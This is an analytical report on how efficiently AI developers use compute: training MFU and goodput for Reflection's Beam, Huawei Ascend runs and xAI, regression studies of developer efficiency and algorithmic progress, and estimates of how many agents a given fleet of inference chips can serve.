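Reflection published enough about Beam to trace how much of the hardware's rated speed ended up in the model. The main stage of training, known as pretraining, took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. When the job was running smoothly its MFU was 21%. Averaged over every step, including slow periods after restarts, it was 18%. Goodput was 77.0%. So:

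share of rated speed that reached the model = 18% × 77.0% = about 14%

The token count can be used to check this result. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the peak speed Reflection assumes, 2,250 trillion FLOP per second each, its GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days. The training therefore used about 13% of what the GPUs could have done, which is close enough given the rounding. An outsider could have done this calculation without knowing the MFU or the goodput.

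Multiplying MFU by goodput works only with the right kind of MFU. Using the smooth-running figure of 21% gives 16%, which is too high. An MFU calculated from total tokens and total days, as in the check above, already includes the lost time, so multiplying it by goodput would count that loss twice.

The job recovered from failures 103 times. After a failure, it typically took 9.7 minutes to complete a step again, so 103 typical restarts would take about 17 hours, or 3% of the run. But Reflection lost 23% of the run in all, about five days. It used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and excluding that time would raise goodput to about 83%. Most of the remaining loss probably came from repeated steps and a few much longer stoppages.

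Goodput also leaves out some of the computation lost to a restart. After each restart, the job typically took 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before its speed had fully recovered. This loss appears in the MFU, as part of the gap between 21% and 18%.

Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the training steps with fixes that included better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which is 26% more useful time from the same chips. That period lasted only 3.4 days, so some of the improvement may have been luck, but the result suggests that goodput in the first weeks of a run can understate what an operator could soon achieve.

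### Training on Huawei's chips

Part of the case for US export controls is that Chinese developers will do worse with domestic chips, so it matters how well they can use those chips. The published MFU figures for Huawei's Ascend chips are surprisingly good, though the best ones come from Huawei itself.

*Pangu Ultra* reports an MFU of over 52% on 8,192 chips, up from 43% before the last round of software improvements. The model is dense, so every token uses all of its parameters. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), published a month later, reports 30.0% on about 6,000 chips for a sparse model, up from 18.9% on about 4,000. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model sends each token through only a small part of its network. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips still have to store the whole model and send each token to the part that will process it. Some parts also get more tokens than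 others, so some chips have to wait.

| Run | Who reports it | Chips | Model | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale | ByteDance | 12,288 GPUs | Dense, 175 billion parameters | 55.2% |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 8,192 Ascend | Dense, 135 billion | Over 52% |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 16,384 H100 | Dense, 405 billion | 38–43% |
| T-Rex (further training) | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | Ascend 910C | Sparse, 1.6 trillion | 34.2% |
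| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend | Sparse, 718 billion | 30.0% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 6,144 GB300 | Sparse, 501 billion | 21% |

None of the Ascend figures is an independent measurement, because Huawei sells the chips and the Shenzhen institute was presenting its own software. Huawei's numbers for the sparse model are at least consistent with each other, since tokens per second per chip and MFU both rose by about 60% between the two runs.

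The T-Rex result may be the most informative of the three because it shows where an ordinary user might start. With the published open-source recipe, the team got an MFU of 11.67%. It raised this to 34.22% on the same type of chip by changing how it split the model across the chips, overlapping communication with calculation, and rewriting the slowest operations. A Chinese developer without engineers who can make such changes could easily be getting a third as much useful calculation from its Ascend chips as Huawei's results suggest.

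MFU is a percentage of each chip's own peak, and those peaks differ widely, so the table doesn't show that Ascend chips do more work than Nvidia's. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses a peak of about 353 trillion FLOP per second for its Ascend chips. If the same peak applies to T-Rex, each of its chips delivered about 120 trillion useful FLOP per second, while each of Reflection's GPUs delivered about 470 trillion at an MFU of only 21%.

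### Why MFU figures may not compare

A chip's rated peak depends on the number format. An H100 is rated twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the run in the worked example reaches 42% of the 16-bit peak but only 21% of the 8-bit peak. *CCL-Bench* always divides by the 16-bit peak, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* uses the peak for whichever format the run used. If a run mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, there is no obviously correct peak to use. H100-equivalents cause a similar problem because they count 8-bit speed. An analyst who multiplies a fleet's 8-bit speed by an MFU based on the 16-bit peak gets twice the correct answer.

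The top of the fraction also varies. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds 12 × layers × width × text length for this. About half of that arithmetic relates tokens to later ones, which the model must not use, so *HyperParallel-FSDP* counts only the other half. The choice hardly matters for short texts. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, counting all of the attention arithmetic instead of half raises MFU by 7%. With texts of 131,072 tokens, it raises MFU by 55%.

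Reflection's MFU calculation leaves out attention, which made up about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pretraining. Reflection reports an MFU of only 7.7% for a later stage with texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Some of the drop may come from the uncounted attention work, which grows with text length.

Measurement tools can also use different methods for different hardware. *CCL-Bench* bases its figure for GPUs on the time a whole training step takes, but its figure for Google's TPUs only on the time spent on operations that include model arithmetic. Leaving out the time when the chip is only waiting or communicating inflates the TPU figure.

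Some work has a low MFU for good reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and then learns from the results, and most of the chips run inference to produce the attempts. Inference took around 80% of the resources in Reflection's reinforcement learning run, which used about 10,500 GPUs. A model writes its output one token at a time, so inference usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic. Suppose a fifth of the chips do the training at an MFU of 20%. An analyst who counts only the training arithmetic but divides by the peak arithmetic speed of all the chips would get an MFU of 4%, even if the run is going very well.

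A figure for one job also leaves out the rest of the fleet. Reflection assigns 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to its main job. The other eight do less important work and can take over if something fails. Beam's 6,144 GPUs would have been in 96 racks with 6,912 GPUs in total. The job's MFU doesn't cover the other 768 or any chips the company had elsewhere.

### xAI's 11%

In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI, told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors. He called its chips' training performance "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The Information then put xAI's MFU at about 11%. A researcher at a rival company called that figure appallingly low, though he said that most competitors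 struggle to pass 40%.

Many people took this to mean that xAI was using 11% of its chips. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, equated it with about 60,000 working GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* described the other 89% of the computing power as going to waste. By that standard, a competitor at 40% would be wasting 60% of its own chips, and nobody runs large training jobs at anything near 100%. It makes more sense to compare xAI with what other developers achieve:

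500,000 × (11% ÷ 40%) = 137,500

xAI was getting about as much useful calculation from 500,000 GPUs as a competitor at 40% utilization would get from 137,500 of the same kind. That is still very poor, but more than twice as good as the common reading suggests.

The 137,500 figure depends on 40% being the right comparison, which it may not be. The highest figures in the table above are for dense models, and those for sparse models are lower. If xAI was training a sparse model, Beam's average of 18% might be a fairer comparison, and xAI's chips would then do as much work as about 306,000 chips running at that rate. If xAI measured against the 8-bit peak and its rivals against the 16-bit peak, the 137,500 would double to 275,000. It's also unclear whether the 11% covers training jobs or the whole fleet. The Information partly attributes the low figure to training being "bursty", because researchers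 stop to study their results before deciding what to run next. Those gaps lower the average for a fleet, but not the MFU of a job while it is running.

Still, Nicolls presumably knew how xAI calculated its figures, and he found the performance embarrassing. The number was probably bad on any definition, though it's unclear how bad.

The explanations for xAI's low utilization are incomplete. Tom's Hardware cites analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, who blame the mix of three generations of Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, the site Anthropic later leased, where fast chips had to wait for slow ones. This is plausible, but the site held only about 220,000 of xAI's GPUs. Mujtaba points to immature software and networking, and the T-Rex team's starting point of 11.67% shows that untuned software alone can produce a figure this low. Peers, in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm*, suggests weak demand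 for Grok, which would explain idle chips but not slow training. xAI's internal usage data is also in some doubt, since a blog's summary of The Information's reporting, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), mentions teams rerunning finished tests to look busier.

In May, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had nearly finished new training software for a cluster of 220,000 GB300s. He claimed that it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's framework, according to International Business Times Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster*. A tenfold improvement on an MFU of 11% would be 110%, which is impossible, so Musk must have been comparing it with something slower. Tokens per second, together with the size of the model, would be much better evidence of whether xAI has fixed the problem.

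### Fast calculation on the wrong run

MFU counts all the arithmetic that a model requires, even if the developer should have trained a different model. If one developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters at 50% MFU, and another trains a sparse model that uses 20 billion parameters per token at 20% MFU, the second processes twice as many tokens per second on the same chips. If both models learn equally well from each token, the second developer finishes training in half the time despite its lower MFU.

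Huawei's comparison of Pangu Ultra with Meta's largest Llama 3 model shows how large such differences might be in practice. Huawei reports that Pangu scored better on most of the hard benchmarks with about 29% of the training FLOP. Huawei chose the benchmarks, and Llama was an older model, so the comparison probably overstates Pangu's advantage. But if the 29% is right, Meta would have needed an MFU of about 180% to finish training as quickly as Huawei on the same chips, which is impossible because MFU cannot exceed 100%.

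Goodput has the same limitation, because developers measure it within a single run. If a company trains for three weeks at a goodput of 95% and then abandons the model, almost all of that time still counts as productive in the run's records.

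## How well a developer turns calculation into model quality

A large developer effect suggests that a company does something well besides calculating fast, such as choosing its data or designing its models. To measure this effect, an analyst has to compare models with the same compute and release date. The date matters because methods spread, and even a mediocre developer in 2025 could use some that nobody had in 2023.

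Two developers almost never train with the same compute on the same date, so comparing them requires a statistical model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) builds one from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds large differences between developers, but its ranking of individual companies is odd enough to raise doubts about what the method measures.

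### Comparing 809 models

The study measures quality by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with an adjustment for guessing. For compute it uses the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. It then fits this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Log-odds suit test scores because scores flatten out near 100%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds at any starting score, which raises a score of 50% to 69% but a score of 90% only to 95%.

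The period effect is the whole field's gain from one period to the next, across three periods of nine months to a year each. The developer effect is the average advantage of each of ten named companies over a group of small developers. The rest is specific to the individual model. The equation therefore assumes that a company's advantage stayed the same from 2022 to 2025 and was as large for big models as for small ones.

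Compute and the developer effect both add to the log-odds, so an analyst can convert one into the other:

compute factor = 10^(developer effect ÷ 0.79)

Microsoft's effect is 1.41. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.78, and 10 to the power of 1.78 is about 60, so a small developer would have needed about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score. Where a small developer's model scored 30%, a Microsoft model with the same compute would typically have scored about 64%.

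The factors for Microsoft (60.5) and DeepSeek (2.3) come directly from the study, and the others below are calculated from its published coefficients. The last column comes from a separate regression on the 61 larger models from the ten companies.

| Developer | Developer effect (standard error) | Equivalent compute factor | Rank among larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | 10 |
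| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 | 4 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 | 7 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 | 8 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 | 5 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 6 |

Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. After removing the effects of compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

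### How much compute explains

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects explain 14 to 18%, and progress shared by the whole field explains only a few per cent. Another 47% is specific to individual models. The study calculates these shares by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit. Among models of similar size from major developers, the developer's share can reach 34%.

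The study's best-known figure, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, is a different measure, the share of the top model's own estimated log-odds that comes from the compute term. That share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. This share depends on where the compute scale starts, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's estimates, extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 for being inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

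I would be wrong to leave the matter there, because the result depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

 The study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a reader puts it at about 2 × 10²⁶, which would cut compute's contribution from 2.9 to 1.9. The slope matters as well. Among the larger models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and at that rate compute would have contributed 1.7. (An analyst shouldn't apply both corrections at once, since overstated compute for the biggest models would itself make the slope look too flat.)

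Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute they had taken from that outside source. The top model was then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and they again concluded that compute was the main driver. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP (about 6.3 × 10²⁵). Another comment on the MIRI post cites an Epoch AI estimate about 17 times lower, 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for V3.2-Exp, a later version of the same model. The likely reason for the gap is that V3 is a sparse model. It uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and only those belong in the calculation.

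With Epoch's figure, compute would have contributed about 0.5 in log-odds to DeepSeek V3's lead over Llama 2, rather than 1.5. The two models' scores are 1.8 apart (the study's table gives 2.5, which doesn't match the scores), so compute would explain less than a third of the improvement. Compute surely mattered a great deal at the frontier, but 80 to 90% is too precise a claim for data like these.

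### Microsoft near the top, DeepSeek at the bottom

DeepSeek is famous for getting good results from little compute, so its last place is a useful test of the method. The sparse-model problem may explain much of this low ranking. If the study overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model 17-fold, the company's true factor would be about 38 instead of 2.3, and it would rank third.

Model size explains more of the differences between developers. Microsoft appears 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the whole sample, but only 1.3 times as efficient among the larger models. Its high rank therefore comes mainly from small models and would be a poor guide to what the company could do with a frontier-sized training run. Nvidia's rank is even less stable. It ties for first place overall but comes last among larger models, where Meta appears more than 20,000 times as efficient. No real difference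 in skill could be that large, so the figure probably reflects a handful of unusual models.

Converting to compute also magnifies small errors, because the uncertain slope is in an exponent. Moving the slope up or down by one standard error changes Microsoft's factor from 60 to 27 or 230. OpenAI's 95% range runs from 0.2 to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency.

xAI's first place among larger models is hard to believe too. One commenter on the MIRI post describes Grok 3, its 2025 model, as widely believed to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is only an opinion, but the study's estimate for xAI rests on very few models and on compute figures from outside the company. The results are decent evidence that developers differ in efficiency. They are weak evidence about which developer is best.

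### Training on other models' output

A developer can save a lot of compute by using an existing model to train a new one. In distillation, the developer trains the new model to reproduce the output of a stronger one, known as the teacher. The developer can also have an existing model write or rewrite the training text, known as synthetic data. Either way, the new model benefits from computation that went into the existing one, which the usual FLOP count leaves out.

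Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. In a regression like the MIT study's, this would appear as an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold.

Something similar happens in the study's example of progress in small models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's older Flan UL2 (18.0% against 16.6%) with a fiftieth of the compute, and Mertens and colleagues attribute about half the gain to Nvidia's developer effect. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, so it evidently leaves out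 the original model's training.

Microsoft's Phi series of small models relied heavily on synthetic data, which may account for much of its lead. A later Microsoft model, MAI-Thinking-1, could provide a fairer test. Researchers quoted in the AI newsletter Latent Space say Microsoft trained it without distillation or synthetic data, and they praise its technical report for unusual detail.

Whether distillation counts as skill depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that turns another developer's model into a good, cheap one is using its resources well, and its customers needn't care how. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without letting developers reach new ones with the same compute. An official who wants to know what a developer could do without access to its rivals' models should add the compute used to train the original model to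 the developer's total.

### Experiments, later training and the choice of test

The study counts the compute used in a model's final training run but not the compute the developer used beforehand. Suppose developer A uses 18 units of compute on experiments and 2 on its final run, while developer B uses 10 on each. If their models get the same score, A is five times as efficient by the study's method, although both developers used 20 units. Since final runs account for a minority of research compute, the method usually leaves out more compute than it counts.

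It also misses much of the training that comes later. The sample includes 770 models from a public leaderboard, which were built on 211 base models. The study often gave an adapted model the same token count as its base model. This matters little for light adaptation, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it had no data on the compute they use to do so. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. A ranking that stops in March 2025 and leaves these models out is weak evidence of who is ahead in late 2026.

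The developer effect also depends on the choice of test, because a single test partly measures what each developer was aiming for. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some developers had probably worked harder on mathematics than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They still found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern.

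### How fast the rest of the field improves

To judge a developer fairly, an analyst also has to know how much the field improved between the release dates of the models being compared. Suppose a company matches a rival's model six months later with a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold each year, a typical developer would have cut compute by a factor of 1.7 in six months, so the company is nearly three times as efficient as the field. If it falls 60-fold each year, a typical developer would have cut compute by a factor of 7.7, so the company is less efficient than the field.

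Published estimates cover that whole range. People usually call this improvement algorithmic progress, although better data probably accounts for much of it.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | Main training stage, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Leading models, without distilled ones |
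| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | One researcher's best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× | Cheapest model at each level of ability, 2023–2025 |

The threefold annual figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) was long the standard. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 7.5 times between the first and last periods, which works out at a similar rate of about 3.5 times a year.

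Ho and colleagues got their higher figure by first estimating how much ability extra compute adds when methods stay fixed, using families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. They then attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. The result depends heavily on which family is used. It is a factor of 4 a year with Llama 2 and a factor of 20 a year with Llama 3.1.

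MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took a simpler approach, tracking the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of ability. That amount fell by a factor of 2 to almost 30,000 per year, depending on the level, so the average depends on how the levels are weighted. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Removing both lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that claim.

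MIRI's number is high partly because it measures catching up, which includes distillation. It is suitable for estimating how soon a follower could match today's best model, but would be misleading as an estimate of how fast the leaders are improving their methods.

Different estimates may agree only by coincidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools evidence from training and inference prices, on the grounds that they give similar rates after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues against reading much into such agreement, because inference costs fall mostly through distilling large models into small ones. That objection seems right to the extent that the two kinds of evidence have different causes, since they may then not keep moving together.

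In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If a company with excellent methods can win without a huge training run, it may not do one. The data will then make compute look less useful than it is, and too much of the progress will be attributed to better methods. Whitfill roughly calculates that the 2024 study may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold, which would reduce it from 3 times a year to 13% a year. He stresses that other differences between the data sets could explain the gap. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the companies with the best methods also have the most data.

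The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale of the test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained older and newer kinds of language model at small sizes. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements they tested were together equivalent to only about 8 times as much compute, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for a decade of progress. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. A later version of the paper attributes close to 90% of the gains, measured in logarithms, to improvements whose advantage grows with scale. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for large models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude.

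The MIT study's coefficients are consistent with efficiency gains that depend on scale. Shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute in the whole sample, but about 50 times among the major developers' larger models. However, a direct test found no statistically significant change in the value of compute over time. If efficiency gains do depend on scale, a developer that looks 60 times better with small models might have no advantage with large ones.

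This uncertainty affects any government rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites training efficiency improvements of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. After two years of improvement at 3 times a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60 times a year, it would need less than 3 × 10²² FLOP.

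Another approach compares developers with the best performers rather than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate how high the best models score for a given amount of training compute. A developer whose models score well below that estimate could probably improve without more chips, so the gap is a rough measure of latent capacity. Like comparisons with the average, this method doesn't account for distillation, because training a small model on a large one's output raises the estimate.

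### Researchers and compute for experiments

A developer effect doesn't explain why a company is good at making models. Its researchers and the compute they have for experiments are the obvious candidates, but public data can't easily separate their contributions because both inputs have grown quickly at the same time. Staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by roughly 140% a year since the launch of ChatGPT, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

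Some evidence suggests that compute limits what good researchers can do. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team describes a review of past advances and some small tests of its own. The team found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. A talented team with few chips may therefore have the right idea but be unable to check it.

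*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, if the developer's compute stopped growing, its models would eventually stop improving, however good its researchers were. The paper also suggests that developers with fixed compute might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

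In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Chinese companies like these stay close to the frontier despite spending so much less, their researchers may be unusually good, or the companies may be learning from their competitors' models. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the comparison is only a partial test of how well a developer uses compute.

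Talent can't fully explain differences in efficiency. The 41-fold spread is between models from the same companies, which presumably shared many of the same staff and tools. Some of those models were built for special purposes that a general exam doesn't measure, and some training runs probably turned out badly.

A cleaner test would change one input while holding the other fixed. Epoch AI suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute. A laboratory could do this by limiting one team's chips for a few months. Outsiders have to wait for events such as the lease of Colossus 1, and even that is hard to interpret because of the expansion at Colossus 2.

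## How much work an actor can serve with a finished model

A developer with an excellent model still needs the means to serve it widely. This deployment capacity depends on memory, chips, software, electricity and a connection to users. An actor that has never trained a model can still have plenty of deployment capacity.

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a student and a cloud company can have the same model, but only the cloud company can offer it to millions of people. Some open models are too large even for a good server. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on one server of Nvidia B200 chips, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*.

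A buyer may also be unable to maintain the right machine. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* relays a Chinese report on "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with an AI model already installed. According to the report, many interested companies gave up after finding that they lacked the technical skills to maintain one.

### Why serving many users is cheaper per user

A model answers a request in two stages, called prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results in memory. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, using those stored results for each token. Prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic, while decode mostly needs fast memory access because the chips have to read the model's weights again for every new token.

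Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each reading can produce one token for a single user or one token each for hundreds of users. With 870 users, the chips must also read each user's cached context, which lengthens the step to about 1.3 milliseconds. The rack then produces 870 times as many tokens as it would for a single user, in 1.5 times as long.

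These speeds are theoretical, but they explain why a company with few users gets so little from its chips. Each time the chips read the model's weights, they can generate one token for every user being served at once, so with few users each read produces few tokens.

H100-equivalents (H100e) are a poor guide to serving because they count only arithmetic. LMSYS compares Nvidia's recent B300 with the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In the number formats used, the B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. When each served V4-Pro to a single user, the B300's best speed was 1.42 times the H20's. This single-user test favors the H20, since arithmetic matters more with many users or long inputs, but a buyer who compared the two chips by arithmetic speed alone would still badly underrate the H20.

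### From chips to simultaneous agents

An agent is a model working through a task with tools, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. A rough estimate of how many an actor can run at once is:

simultaneous agents = inference chips × output per chip × share of capacity used ÷ output per agent

Suppose an actor has 100,000 inference chips that can each produce 1,000 tokens a second, uses 60% of that capacity, and gives each agent 50 tokens a second. It can run 100,000 × 1,000 × 0.6 ÷ 50 = 1.2 million agents. If its software is five times slower, the same chips support only 240,000 agents, and it would need 500,000 chips to run 1.2 million.

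Software can realistically make a fivefold difference to how much work an actor gets from its chips. LMSYS more than doubled the output of its H20s, from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip, by changing only the software. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's on one open model when both used the same general-purpose serving program. With AMD's own program, AMD's chip did better than Nvidia's best system over part of the range. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) claim a 100-fold performance improvement for DeepSeek's V4 in 26 days. A gain that large reflects the poor quality of the first software as much as the quality of the later version.

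The average share of capacity used over a day is right for estimating a day's work, but estimating how many agents can run at once requires the highest share the operator can sustain. A service may average 60% because demand falls while its customers sleep, yet reach 90% at the busiest hour.

### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

An analyst can't choose the formula's output per chip and output per agent independently, because putting more agents on a chip raises its total output but slows each agent down. The table applies LMSYS's measurements of V4-Pro to the same 100,000 chips at 60% use, or 60,000 busy H20s.

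| How the operator runs the chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 requests per chip, 4,000-token inputs | 703 | 22 | 1.92 million |
| 16 requests per chip | 584 | 36 | 960,000 |
| 4 requests per chip, million-token inputs | 177 | 44 | 240,000 |
| 1 request per eight-chip server | 34 | 271 | 7,500 |

The same weights and chips can thus serve almost two million agents slowly or a few thousand very fast. A claim about deployment capacity is nearly meaningless without the speed and input length.

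Even these numbers are too high for a whole fleet, since they cover only the chips that generate output. LMSYS used separate H20s to process the input, a step called prefill, and each could handle at most about 1,060 tokens a second. If every request has 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, each needs 3.8 seconds of chip time for prefill and 1.4 seconds to generate the output. Nearly three-quarters of the chips would be needed for prefill, which cuts the top row from 1.92 million agents to about 520,000.

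Agents, however, reread mostly the same text at every turn, and a good system keeps its notes from the previous turn. If it can reuse nine-tenths of them, the total recovers to about 1.5 million. Managing memory well can therefore matter more than owning twice as many chips.

Memory also limits how many agents a system can serve, because the system has to hold each agent's notes even while the agent waits for a tool to finish. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on eight B300s and on eight B200s. The B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of notes and handled 384 sessions, while the B200s had room for 22 million and handled 196, or roughly 112,000 tokens a session on both. The B300 has room for almost twice as many notes with only 50% more memory because the weights take up the same space on either chip, which leaves most of the extra memory free for users.

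For newer chips, Epoch AI adjusted its theoretical model to fit 111 real tests and estimated that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can produce 400,000 output tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip. This assumes 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output and includes the time spent processing the input (prefill). At Epoch's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second per user, 100,000 such chips at 60% use could serve around 9.5 million users at once. With 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch's estimate of the output of all the world's chips of this generation falls to one-fortieth.

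Power may limit an actor before chips do. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt. It replays real sessions, doubles the number of agents until the service becomes too slow, and then searches for the exact limit. In the least demanding tier, three-quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must get their first token within ten seconds. The strictest tier raises the required speed to 180 tokens a second and cuts the maximum wait to three seconds.

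Nvidia reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 in the strictest tier. Some of the gap may come from better tuning, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. The benchmark also counts only the power the chips draw, so a data centre that also uses power for cooling would run fewer agents per megawatt.

Finally, users must be able to reach the service. Text needs little bandwidth. At about four bytes a token, 1.2 million agents each writing 50 tokens a second produce only around 2 gigabits a second in total. Delays, unreliable connections and legal barriers are more likely than bandwidth to limit access.

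### Why token counts don't compare

Outsiders rarely know how a company has set up its chips, so they look at what it serves. The most popular measure is the number of tokens, which is easy to misread.

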